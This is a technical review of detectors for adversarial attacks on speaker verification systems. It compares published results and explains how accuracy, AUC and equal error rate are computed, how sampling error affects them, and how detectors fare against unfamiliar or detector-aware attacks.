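The difference arises partly because the image classifiers performed much worse without an estimate of the perturbation, so even a mediocre one helped them. Speech classifiers already do well on the raw recording, perhaps because they pool over time.

Souri et al. and Yao et al. trained their estimators jointly with the classifier, so the estimators learned to preserve the information useful for classification. AdvEst trained its denoiser separately, with clean speech as the only target.

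Nicholson and Emanuele's best estimator required no training. They compressed the attacked image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and subtracted the compressed copy from the attacked image. JPEG treats training and test images alike, so its success is consistent with the idea that AdvEst's denoiser behaved differently on recordings it had already seen. Compressed sensing, which also requires no training and rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels, reached only 55.39%, so the choice of estimator matters a great deal.

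Nicholson and Emanuele also trained every network four times from different random starting points. Accuracy with the JPEG estimates had a standard deviation of 0.83 points across these runs. Joshi and colleagues give only one figure per arrangement, so a difference as small as the 1.44 points between raw audio and estimates could be partly luck. The four-point gain from the mixed arrangement is harder to attribute to luck.

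### From naming attacks to detecting them

Joshi and colleagues (2024) turned this pipeline into a binary detector. It runs the recording through the same pre-trained denoiser and subtracts the denoised speech from the recording. The difference goes to a LightResNet34 (their name for Thin-ResNet34), which now has two outputs, one for genuine and one for adversarial.

They trained the network on estimated perturbations, although the 2022 experiment had favoured true ones. They practically had to, because the true perturbation of a genuine recording is zero at every sample, and a network trained on true perturbations would learn to associate genuine speech with complete silence. In use, no denoiser reproduces a recording perfectly, so subtracting its output from the recording always leaves a residue, and such a network might flag every genuine recording as adversarial.

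When the classifier is given estimated perturbations, its genuine examples are the denoiser's errors on genuine speech, and it has to distinguish these from errors mixed with a perturbation. The 2022 paper describes training the denoiser only on attacked recordings, so it always had something to remove. The denoiser may therefore remove a little from genuine recordings too, leaving a false trace that resembles a faint attack. The classifier can learn to recognise such traces, but they could make the faintest real attacks harder to detect.

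Joshi and colleagues (2024) report an AUC of 0.982, meaning that their detector scores a random adversarial utterance above a random genuine one about 98% of the time. They do not compare this detector with one that receives the raw recording, so we can't tell how much the denoiser contributed to the result, or whether it helped at all.

Other evidence is mixed. In the 2022 experiment, a network trained and tested on estimates was worse at identifying which attack was used than one that used raw audio. On CIFAR-10, however, Souri and colleagues' classifier recognised only 12% of clean images when given the image alone, and all of them when also given the estimate. Gong and colleagues' binary image classifier had exceeded 99% accuracy without any estimate, so the 12% result may be specific to Souri and colleagues' setup.

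### Comparing two classifiers

Joshi and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment without the denoiser so that it would not affect their comparison of classifier designs. They trained two classifiers to identify the eight attack versions from raw audio. One was a LightResNet34 and the other was an ECAPA-TDNN, which uses attention to weight some parts of a recording more than others. All the attacks targeted the same LightResNet34 victim model. The LightResNet34 classifier was right 86.48% of the time and the ECAPA-TDNN 84.79%.

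| Attack version | LightResNet34 | ECAPA-TDNN | LightResNet34's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 91.7% | 74.4% | 17.3 |
| FGSM | 94.5% | 90.9% | 3.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 96.0% | 92.9% | 3.1 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 80.3% | 78.4% | 1.9 |
| BIM | 85.9% | 84.5% | 1.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.0 |
| PGD, L2 | 42.1% | 54.0% | −11.9 |

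The two networks differ most on the L1 and L2 versions of PGD, which both tend to confuse. The LightResNet34 labels more of these recordings L1, so it looks strong on L1 and weak on L2. Across both versions, it classifies about 67% of the recordings correctly, and the ECAPA-TDNN about 64%.

The 86.48% seems low beside the 92.23% that a network of the same design achieved on raw audio in 2022. However, the 86.48% excludes genuine speech, which is easy to classify. Villalba and colleagues' 90.2% includes genuine speech, and it drops to about 85.5% if only the attacks are counted, based on the numbers of test recordings in Joshi and colleagues (2024). The 2022 score may also include genuine speech, but that paper defines the task as identifying the attack in an adversarial recording, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

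The comparison is only a weak reason to prefer the LightResNet34 for detection. Neither classifier had to distinguish genuine speech from attacks, and much of the difference between them is in how they separate two kinds of PGD attack, both of which a detector would flag anyway.

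## Accuracy, AUC and equal error rate computed from detector scores

Testing a detector produces two lists of detector scores, one for adversarial utterances and one for genuine ones. Accuracy, AUC and equal error rate (EER) each reduce the two lists to a single number, and they can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Ten made-up scores are enough to show how each one works:

| Utterances | Detector scores |
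|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Genuine | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

### Three measures of the same ten scores

The detector flags every utterance whose score exceeds a threshold t. If there are Nₐ adversarial utterances with scores aᵢ, and N_g genuine ones with scores gⱼ, its two error rates are:

miss rate M(t) = (number of aᵢ ≤ t) / Nₐ

false alarm rate F(t) = (number of gⱼ > t) / N_g

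At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the adversarial utterance that scored 0.35 and wrongly flags the genuine one that scored 0.70. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are both one in five, or 20%.

**Accuracy** is the share of all utterances that the detector gets right. Writing π for the adversarial share of the test set, Nₐ / (Nₐ + N_g), gives:

accuracy(t) = 1 − [ π M(t) + (1 − π) F(t) ]

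Here π is 0.5 and the accuracy is 80%.

**AUC** needs no threshold. It compares every adversarial score with every genuine one and counts how often the adversarial score is higher:

AUC = (1 / Nₐ N_g) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(aᵢ, gⱼ)

where c is 1 if aᵢ > gⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each beat all five genuine scores, 0.60 beats four and 0.35 beats three. That makes 22 wins out of 25, so the AUC is 0.88. A detector that scores at random would get about 0.5.

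**EER** is the value of M and F at a threshold where they are equal. In the example, they are equal at any threshold from 0.40 up to just below 0.60, and the EER is 20%.

In a finite test set, the two error rates are often not equal at any threshold. Wu, Martin and Kacker (2011), in *Measures, Uncertainties, and Significance Test in Operational ROC Analysis*, take the threshold where the gap between them is smallest and average the two rates. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the same rule. For example, without the genuine utterance that scored 0.10, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 would be 25%. The closest the two rates would come is 20% and 25%, so the EER would be 22.5%.

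### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of attacks caught, 1 − M, against the false alarm rate for every threshold.

The curve for the ten scores starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above 0.95 and the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each adversarial score it passes moves the curve up by 0.2, and each genuine score moves it right by 0.2. The curve climbs three steps to a height of 0.6, then moves right at the genuine score of 0.70, up at 0.60, right at 0.40 and up at 0.35, where it reaches the top. From there it runs right to the top right corner.

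The area under this staircase is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88, the same as the AUC from counting pairs. The two are always equal because each step to the right adds a column whose height is the share of adversarial scores above one genuine score. Wu, Martin and Kacker note that the area, computed with the trapezoidal rule, equals the Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard measure of how often values in one group exceed values in another. Ties count half because the trapezoidal rule uses a sloping line where an adversarial and a genuine score tie.

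The plot also shows the EER. The two error rates are equal along the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the staircase meets this diagonal at a false alarm rate of 0.2 and a detection rate of 0.8, so the EER is 0.2.

### What happens when every score shifts

Suppose a different microphone, or a different victim system, lowers all ten scores by 0.35:

| Utterances | Detector scores after the shift |
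|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.25, 0.00 |
| Genuine | 0.35, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15, −0.25 |

A threshold of 0.5 now catches only two of the five attacks. There are no false alarms, but accuracy falls to 70%. AUC and EER stay the same because the utterances are still ranked in the same order, though the thresholds that give the EER now run from 0.05 to just below 0.25.

AUC and EER measure how well a detector ranks utterances, so transforming the scores without changing their order doesn't affect either metric. For example, Li and colleagues' detector score, log p, has the same AUC and EER as p. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. The EER depends on a threshold too, but the researcher finds that threshold afterwards, using the test set's labels.

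Li and colleagues (2020) found such a shift when they trained a detector on attacks against their i-vector verifier and tested it on attacks against their r-vector verifier. Its EER was 6.27%, so it would have been about 93.7% accurate at the equal-error threshold, but its actual accuracy was only 72.45%. The same detector had been 99.87% accurate on attacks against the i-vector verifier, with genuine speech from the same ten test speakers, so it can't have been raising many false alarms. Nearly all the errors must have been misses, with about 55% of the attacked utterances falling below the detector's cut-off. Li and colleagues conclude that the detector still works but needs "a shifted operating point".

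That remedy is harder to apply in a deployed system, such as a bank's, than in a research paper, because finding the equal-error threshold takes labelled examples of the new attack. A threshold tuned on one set of recordings may also be wrong for the next. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, describe a speaker verifier with an EER of about 0.1% on very clean speech. Its actual error rate on that speech was far higher because the calibration used to turn its scores into decisions did not transfer to those recordings.

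### Accuracy at the equal-error threshold

At the equal-error threshold t*, M and F both equal the EER, so the class shares drop out:

accuracy(t*) = 1 − [ π · EER + (1 − π) · EER ] = 1 − EER

If the example had nine copies of each genuine utterance, a threshold of 0.5 would produce one miss and nine false alarms among 50 utterances, and accuracy would still be 80%. At other thresholds, the balance between genuine and adversarial utterances matters much more. After the shift, the detector made three misses and no false alarms at 0.5, which gave 70% accuracy on ten utterances. With the extra copies, the same three misses would give 94%.

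The identity also gives the EER a practical meaning. Someone who knows the score distributions can choose the threshold t*, where the total error rate equals the EER for any mix of attacks and genuine speech. The best threshold for a given mix does at least as well. Brümmer and colleagues prove that for well-calibrated scores there is always a mix at which even the best threshold does no better, so the EER is the best threshold's error rate under the least favourable mix.

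Joshi and colleagues (2024) report AUC, accuracy and EER in each of the 14 rows of their detection results. Their first detector has an accuracy of 93.7% and an EER of 6.34%, which add up to 100.04%. In every other row the sum is also between 99.96% and 100.04%, and rounding accuracy to one decimal place explains the differences from 100%. The test sets are not balanced. The first has 5,669 genuine utterances and 10,467 adversarial ones, based on adding up the counts for each attack (Joshi and colleagues print a total of 8,788).

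A threshold fixed in advance would be unlikely to produce such agreement 14 times. By comparison, Li and colleagues' 72.45% and 6.27% add up to less than 79%. Joshi and colleagues probably computed each accuracy at the equal-error threshold of the same test set, though this is an inference from the numbers, since they don't name a threshold in their account of the experiment. If it is right, the accuracy column adds nothing to the EER column, and neither shows how the detector would perform with a threshold chosen beforehand.

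### Converting between AUC and EER

In general, no formula turns an AUC into an EER. One exists if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Measure scores in standard deviations, and let genuine scores have mean 0 and adversarial scores mean d. The difference between a random adversarial score and a random genuine one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, and it is positive with probability

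AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The equal-error threshold lies halfway between the two means, at d/2. An attack goes undetected if its score is more than d/2 below its mean, and a genuine utterance sets off a false alarm if its score is more than d/2 above its own, so

EER = Φ(−d/2)

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) derives the second formula for speaker verifiers whose scores are calibrated log likelihood ratios.

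| Separation d | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.6% |

AUC bunches up near 1. The step from 0.983 to 0.998 looks trivial, but it cuts the EER by about two thirds.

Joshi and colleagues' AUC of 0.982 corresponds to a d of about 2.97 and a predicted EER of 6.9%, but they measured 6.34%. Rounding the AUC to three decimals could explain only about 0.1 percentage points of the gap, so their scores probably don't follow two equal bell curves exactly. Still, the two figures are close enough that a gross error in either is unlikely.

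Real scores can depart much further from this model. *Measurement Uncertainties in Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Wu, Martin and colleagues, 2010) shows a system whose same-speaker and different-speaker scores both have a separate peak near zero, perhaps because of how the system handled anomalous recordings. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer themselves argue that well-calibrated real scores will not be Gaussian, although the model fitted the scores of the verifier they tested quite well.

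### Pooling several attacks

Most detector test sets mix several attack methods, and researchers often publish one AUC for the mixture. If every attack is compared with the same genuine utterances, that figure is a weighted average. Suppose attack k contributes nₖ of the Nₐ adversarial utterances. Grouping the sum over pairs by attack gives:

AUC(pooled) = (1 / Nₐ N_g) Σₖ Σ(i in attack k) Σⱼ c(aᵢ, gⱼ) = Σₖ (nₖ / Nₐ) · AUCₖ

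The second step works because the inner double sum for attack k is nₖ N_g AUCₖ by definition.

In the ten-score example, suppose one attack method produced the scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and another produced 0.60 and 0.35. The first method has an AUC of 1. The second has an AUC of 0.7 because seven of its ten pairs are ranked correctly. The average of the two AUCs, weighted by each method's share of the five scores (3/5 and 2/5), is 0.88.

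The pooled AUC is an average, so it can hide poor detection of one type of attack. In Joshi and colleagues' first test set, 895 of the 10,467 adversarial utterances, about 9%, came from L2-bounded PGD. If the detector had been perfect on everything else, its AUC on those 895 could have been as low as 0.79 and the pooled AUC would still have been 0.982. The three Carlini-Wagner versions made up half of the adversarial utterances, so they count for as much in the pooled AUC as the other five versions together.

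The pooled EER lies between the smallest and largest EERs of the individual attacks. All the attacks share one false alarm curve, which falls as the threshold rises, so the attack that is easiest to detect has the highest equal-error threshold and the hardest has the lowest.

At the easiest attack's threshold, the false alarm rate equals the smallest EER. Every other attack is being tested at or above its own equal-error threshold, so each miss rate is at least that large, and so is their weighted average. At the hardest attack's threshold the reverse holds: the false alarm rate equals the largest EER and no miss rate exceeds it. The pooled miss rate must therefore cross the false alarm rate somewhere between these two thresholds, at a value between the two EERs. (With few utterances, the averaging rule for unequal rates can blur this slightly.)

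It is not the weighted average, though. Each attack's own EER uses the threshold that suits that attack, whereas the pooled EER uses a single threshold for all of them. Take two attacks with d = 4 and d = 1 and equal shares:

| | Easy attack | Hard attack | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.760 | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| EER | 2.3% | 30.9% | 16.6% | 21.1% |

At the pooled threshold the detector misses 42% of the hard attacks and almost none of the easy ones. If the easy attack made up 90% of the adversarial data, the pooled EER would drop to 7.3% with no change to the detector, and at the new threshold it would miss about two thirds of the hard attacks.

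*a-DCF* (2024) strongly discourages further use of a similar measure for speaker verifiers that also have to reject fake speech. That measure is an EER that pools ordinary impostors and spoofing attacks into one class, so it depends on how many of each the test data contains. Detector EERs and AUCs pooled over several attack methods have the same weakness.

### When AUC and EER rank detectors differently

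Two more imaginary detectors, each tested on five adversarial utterances (A) and five genuine ones (G), show how far the measures can diverge. The table lists the utterances from the highest score to the lowest:

| Detector | Order of scores | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | G A A A A G G G G A | 0.64 | 20% |
| Second | A A A G G A A G G G | 0.84 | 40% |

The first detector has the better EER and the second has the better AUC. The first misclassifies only two utterances at its equal-error threshold, but they are at the extreme ends of the list and put nine of the 25 pairs in the wrong order. The second misclassifies four, but all are close to the threshold and put only four pairs in the wrong order. AUC depends on how far an utterance is out of place, whereas EER depends only on which side of one threshold it falls.

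If a detector's EER is e, its ROC curve passes through the point with false alarm rate e and detection rate 1 − e. Since the curve never goes down, the area under it can be anything from (1 − e)² to 1 − e². With an EER of 20%, for example, the AUC can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, the EER determines the AUC, so a disagreement between AUC and EER about which detector is better indicates that the detectors' ROC curves have different shapes.

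Such disagreements occur in practice, but they are usually much smaller. Two of the detectors that Joshi and colleagues tested on the same recordings had AUCs of 0.968 and 0.967, and EERs of 8.06% and 7.92%. Which one is better seems to depend on the measure, though differences this small may not be real.

### Sampling error

If a detector misses a share p of all possible attacks, its miss rate on n independent adversarial utterances will vary from test to test with a standard error of

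SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The example's miss rate of 20% on five utterances has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the figure is nearly useless. For Joshi and colleagues' first detector, the standard error is about 0.25 points for the miss rate and 0.32 for the false alarm rate, taking both rates as 6.34%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, which is roughly half a point for this detector.

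The standard error formula fails when there are very few errors. In one matched test, Li and colleagues' i-vector detector had an EER of 0%, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) recommends Wilson intervals for such cases, adjusted for related data. If the test contained about 1,100 attacked utterances, an unadjusted Wilson interval for zero misses would run from 0% to about 0.35%.

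Both calculations assume that the utterances are independent, and in detector tests they are not. Recordings of one speaker share a voice and often a microphone, so a detector that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. If each speaker supplies m utterances and errors on the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

If a test set had ten speakers with 110 attacked utterances each, and the correlation between errors on the same speaker's utterances were only 0.05, the standard error would be about 2.5 times what it would be if the utterances were independent. The 1,100 utterances would then give about as much information as 170 independent ones. Li and colleagues' test set had ten speakers, but the correlation between errors on it is unknown.

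The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs evaluations of speaker recognition systems, has studied this problem with the bootstrap, which imitates repeated tests by drawing new samples from the existing data. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2010) drew individual scores as though they were independent. In *Data Dependency on Measurement Uncertainties in Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2011), they accounted for repeated use of the same speakers, and the standard errors rose. In *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2017), they reported that accounting for this reuse also makes the standard errors more variable.

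Wu, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Significance Test in Speaker Recognition Data Analysis with Data Dependency*, describe a version with two layers. Adapted to a detector, it would go as follows:

1. Draw as many speakers as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen speaker, draw utterances in the same way.
3. Compute the EER or AUC of the new sample.
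4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

NIST's data had more than 130 speakers, but the bootstrap becomes unreliable with only ten. Fogliato and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when error rates are close to zero, as they are in most matched detector tests.

Utterances in a detector test are also dependent because each adversarial utterance is a copy of a genuine one. Joshi and colleagues' first test set contains at least 1.5 attacked utterances for every genuine one, so many recordings must appear in several attacked versions. It therefore makes sense to resample each recording together with all its attacked copies. The pairing between classes doesn't necessarily widen the confidence interval, because noise in a recording might raise the scores of both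 the original and its copies, causing a false alarm but preventing a miss.

Testing two detectors on the same recordings makes small differences easier to detect. For two EERs with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation of r between them, the test statistic is:

Z = (EER₁ − EER₂) / √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂ )

A Z value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If both standard errors are 0.3 points, a difference of 0.5 points gives a Z of 1.2 when the two detectors' results are uncorrelated, but 2.6 when their correlation r is 0.8. This correlation can be estimated by drawing the same utterances for both detectors in every bootstrap round. A reader can't compute it without the individual scores, and overlapping confidence intervals don't show whether the difference is significant.

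### Training the same detector again

A bootstrap on the test set treats the detector as fixed. Retraining the detector from different random starting values changes the EER on the same recordings, as it changed the accuracy of Nicholson and Emanuele's image classifiers.

*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) reports six such runs for detectors of partly fake recordings. One design had EERs from 7.38% to 8.16% on the evaluation data, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 percentage points. Another ranged from 2.68% to 5.49% on the development data, so the EER from a single run could have varied by a factor of about two.

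The variation can be larger still on unfamiliar data. In *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026), a single run of a fake-speech detector with an extra term in its training loss had an average EER of 30.7% over five collections of speech, against 34.9% without the term, an apparent relative improvement of 12%. A second run with the extra term gave 57.5%, the worst of 24 runs. The two losses were almost equivalent, so the apparent improvement was mostly due to chance.

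The two 2021 detectors detect synthetic speech, and results for adversarial perturbations may vary less between runs. Still, Joshi and colleagues published one EER for each of their two detectors, and the 0.14-point difference is only about half the standard deviation across runs of the steadier 2021 design.

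## Attacks that differ from those in the training data

An attacker can choose a strength or method that the detector's builders never tried. Li and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of both choices by training their small convolutional detector on one kind of attack against the x-vector verifier and testing it on another.

### Weaker and stronger perturbations

The first test varied only the strength of the attack. The BIM detectors were trained at an ε of 0.3, 1 or 2, and the JSMA detectors at 1, 3 or 5.

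| Test attack | Trained on the weakest setting | Trained on the middle setting | Trained on the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 99.83% | 48.65% | 48.61% |
| BIM, ε = 1 | 99.82% | 100.00% | 87.01% |
| BIM, ε = 2 | 99.83% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| JSMA, ε = 1 | 99.44% | 59.84% | 48.61% |
| JSMA, ε = 3 | 99.83% | 100.00% | 98.41% |
| JSMA, ε = 5 | 99.83% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

A detector trained on the weakest perturbations also detects stronger ones, but training on strong perturbations lowers accuracy on the weakest attacks to 48.61% for both methods.

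The repeated figure of 48.61% is probably the accuracy a detector gets by calling every utterance genuine. The BIM detector trained at ε = 2 made no mistakes on its own test set, so it passed every genuine utterance there. The test with weaker attacks uses the same ten speakers and presumably the same genuine recordings, so the detector's accuracy on it is the genuine share of the data plus any attacks it catches. Two detectors trained on different methods are unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless both caught no attacks and genuine speech made up 48.61% of the test set. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues don't publish the exact counts.

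If it is right, subtracting 48.61 from each of the other accuracies and dividing by 51.39, the percentage of samples that are adversarial, gives the detection rate. By this calculation, the BIM detector trained at ε = 2 caught about 75% of the attacks at ε = 1, and the JSMA detector trained at ε = 3 caught about 22% of those at ε = 1. The 48.65% in the table probably means that the detector caught one attack out of more than a thousand.

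A likely reason is that training only requires the detector's boundary to separate genuine speech from the attacks in the training set. Faint training attacks force the boundary close to genuine speech, so stronger attacks fall well beyond it. When the training attacks are strong, the boundary can be farther away, and fainter attacks can fall on the genuine side. With Li and colleagues' five equal steps, BIM at ε = 2 moves nearly every coefficient by 0.4, 1.2 or 2. At ε = 0.3, no coefficient moves by more than 0.3, which is less than the smallest of these training changes.

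Some of the failure may be due to the threshold. Li and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed attacks, as it would have for their attacks on the r-vector verifier, but we cannot tell how many without EERs.

The weak attacks still matter, because BIM at ε = 0.3 raised the verifier's EER to almost 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should train on small perturbations. That advice holds for the range they tested, but they tried no BIM attack weaker than ε = 0.3, and a detector trained at that strength could likewise miss weaker attacks. However, weaker perturbations also fool the verifier less often, which limits the attacker.

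Very faint perturbations are hard to detect even for a classifier trained on them. Villalba and colleagues trained a network on perturbations of every strength, and it classified about a fifth of the attacks 60 decibels below the speech as genuine recordings. Few attacks that faint had succeeded, so the network missed only about 64 of them, roughly the same number as at 50 decibels. On attacks against speaker verification, it missed 28.9% at 60 decibels and 5.0% at 50.

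### A different attack method

Li and colleagues then trained on one method and tested on the other. The matched accuracies are the same as those for BIM at ε = 0.3 and JSMA at ε = 1, so they seem to have used the weakest setting of each. These are the detectors' EERs:

| Test attack | Trained on BIM | Trained on JSMA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.18% | 10.15% | 0.46% |
| JSMA | 50.55% | 0.46% | 0.92% |

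The detector trained on BIM does no better than chance on JSMA. Its accuracy is again 48.61%, so it probably flagged almost none of the attacks. Its EER is above 50%, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

A detector trained on JSMA works much better on BIM, although its accuracy is just 57.73%. At its usual threshold, it caught only 18% or 19% of the BIM attacks, by the same conversion as before. But most of these attacks scored higher than most genuine speech, and at the right threshold the detector would have missed about 10% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the genuine speech.

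Li and colleagues note the asymmetry without explaining it. It may come from how the two methods spread their changes. BIM alters practically every coefficient by a little, while JSMA alters at most about 3% of them in a four-second recording but, at ε = 1, moves each of those by 0.5 or 1. A detector trained on BIM can rely on a disturbance that runs through the whole recording, which is missing under JSMA because nearly all of the recording is untouched. A detector trained on JSMA has to respond to a few isolated jumps. BIM's jumps are smaller but occur everywhere, which could raise the pooled statistics enough for a recording to score above genuine speech but still below the cut-off. That would fit both the low accuracy and the moderate EER.

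The same strength effect could also explain the asymmetry. For a four-second recording, a JSMA perturbation at ε = 1 has an L2 norm of at most about 12, while a BIM perturbation at ε = 0.3 can reach 29. JSMA also raised the verifier's EER less, to only 20.41%. If JSMA was the weaker attack, the detector trained on it should transfer better. Testing the BIM detector on JSMA at ε = 5 would help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues published no such test.

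Training on both methods brought both EERs below 1%, though a detector trained on only one method did slightly better on that method. Li and colleagues recommend training on as many known attack methods as possible and expect that a good combination would also help against new ones. Their experiment doesn't test this, since the combined detector was tested only on the two methods it was trained on.

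The result has been influential, although it covers only one pair of methods and ten test speakers. Wang and colleagues (2025) describe binary classifiers as weak against new perturbation methods, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, give the same weakness as a reason for building a detector that needs no attacks in training. However, classifiers do not always fall to chance on a new method. When Joshi and colleagues (2024) left one method out of a mixed training set, the EER on that method stayed below 15%.

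### What the "unknown attack" figures measure

The abstract of *AdvEst*, by Joshi and colleagues (2022), reports detecting unknown attacks with an EER of about 9%. This figure is not directly comparable to Li and colleagues' 50.55% because it comes from a different task.

The task comes from Villalba and colleagues, who wanted to find new kinds of attack in order to add them to a database. They trained their signature network on genuine speech, FGSM, BIM and PGD, and held back the three Carlini-Wagner versions as the unknown attacks. A PLDA model, of the kind that verifiers use to compare voices, then compared the test recording's signature x with the signatures Xᵢ of each of the N known classes:

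score = −log [ (1/N) Σᵢ P(x, Xᵢ | same class) / P(x, Xᵢ | different classes) ]

The score is high if the recording resembles none of the known classes, which is supposed to indicate a new attack. A low score can mean either a familiar attack or genuine speech.

Both research groups computed the EER in two ways. The first test contained only attacks, and the system had to separate unfamiliar attacks from familiar ones. This setup assumes an oracle, a perfect detector that has already removed all genuine speech. The second test also included genuine speech.

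| System | Attacks only | With genuine speech |
|---|---|---|
| Villalba and colleagues, raw recording | 19% | 37.3% |
| Joshi and colleagues (2022), raw recording | 21.36% | 42.86% |
| Joshi and colleagues (2022), true perturbation | 17.04% | 39.43% |
| Joshi and colleagues (2022), trained and tested on estimates | 20.75% | 41.45% |
| Joshi and colleagues (2022), trained on true perturbations, tested on estimates | 9.06% | 37.99% |

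The 9% is the attacks-only figure for the last arrangement. With genuine speech included, the same arrangement has an EER of 37.99%.

The oracle is a large assumption because it must recognise an unknown attack as an attack before passing it to the second stage. A bank needs a detector that can do this, and it is uncertain whether real detectors can. If a real detector mistakes a new attack for genuine speech, the recording never reaches the second stage, where it would have been identified as new.

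The size of the claimed improvement also depends on which baseline is used. Joshi and colleagues report a gain of about 12 percentage points over their previous work, measured from their own rerun of the older method, which had an error rate of 21.36%. Measured from the 19% published in 2021, the gain is 10 points. When the test includes genuine speech, the new method's 37.99% is slightly worse than the 37.3% published in 2021, though still better than the rerun's 42.86%.

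The rise in equal error rate from 9% to 38% suggests that the score can hardly tell genuine speech from Carlini-Wagner attacks. Suppose genuine speech made up half of the known recordings and the scores were the same in both versions of the test. At the equal-error threshold, the average false alarm rate over genuine speech and familiar attacks is 37.99%. The rate for familiar attacks alone is at most 9.06%, because the threshold is higher than in the attacks-only test. So at least 2 × 37.99 − 9.06, or about 67%, of the genuine recordings must have scored above the threshold, compared with 62% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. The real proportions may differ, but genuine speech would have to make up more than about 55% of the known recordings before the attacks could score above the threshold more often than genuine speech.

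A better denoiser would not necessarily solve this. Joshi and colleagues also gave the network the true perturbations, and the EER was still 39.43%. The true perturbation of a genuine recording is silence, so volume alone would distinguish it from any attack. If the experiment used silence for genuine speech, the inputs contained enough information to detect the attacks, but the score did not capture it.

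The two groups also tried to detect whether two recordings contained the same attack. Villalba and colleagues had an EER of 12.6% for pairs of familiar attacks and 41.5% for pairs of Carlini-Wagner attacks. Joshi and colleagues lowered the Carlini-Wagner EER to 29.01% by training on true perturbations and testing on estimates. Training on estimates had worked just as well for familiar attacks, but it gave 40.77% for Carlini-Wagner attacks, the worst of their four arrangements. What a network learns from the denoiser's estimates seems to be specific to the attacks in its training data.

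Neither paper gives the figure that would matter most to a bank, the EER for genuine speech against unknown attacks alone.

### Attackers who know the detector

The attackers in all these experiments targeted only the victim system and ignored the detector. Joshi and colleagues tested the binary detector they published in 2024 against the same kind of attacker, so its AUC of 0.982 applies to attackers who do not know that a detector exists or do not try to evade it.

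An attacker who knows about the detector looks for a perturbation that changes the verifier's decision and also keeps the detector score low. Fewer perturbations meet both requirements, so the attack usually succeeds less often or makes a more audible change. Researchers have studied such attackers in speaker verification, but with detectors other than binary classifiers trained on attacks. For example, the MEH-FEST detector in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) calculates the minimum energy at high frequencies.

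The FraudWhistler detector distorts a recording in several ways and checks whether the verifier's score stays stable. Wang and colleagues (2024) first tried 15 kinds of distortion and measured how much further the score dropped for adversarial recordings than for genuine ones. When attackers ignored the distortion, the adversarial scores dropped further for all 15. When attackers took it into account, the adversarial scores dropped less than the genuine ones for seven of the 15, so a detector looking for instability under those seven would have rated the attacks as more genuine than real speech.

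They built the detector from six of the distortions that held up better. Its accuracy was 98.7% against unaware attackers and 84% in what they call the worst case with aware ones. Both figures count an attack as stopped if the detector flags it or if it fails to fool the verifier. In the verification test with unaware attackers, the detector flagged 87.8% of the attacks, while 97.6% counted as stopped.

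Wang and colleagues also measured accuracies below 84% when the aware attacker used larger perturbations. The attacker's success rate rose to about 75%, at which point the perturbation was less than 15 decibels below the speech. They argue that people would notice such recordings, and they define the worst case as the perturbation strength at which human listeners and the detector are equally accurate, but an automated phone line has no human listener. By their description, the 31 volunteers in the listening test heard only adversarial recordings, so the test doesn't measure how often people would mistake genuine speech for an attack.

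As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of a trained binary classifier for speaker verification against an attacker who knows the classifier. The detector in *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the recording and compares the verifier's scores before and after. It flagged 96.9% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, but all 1,000 test attacks used PGD and targeted only the verifier. Bai and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who know the defence, but the defence was a purifier and the measure was the verifier's EER.

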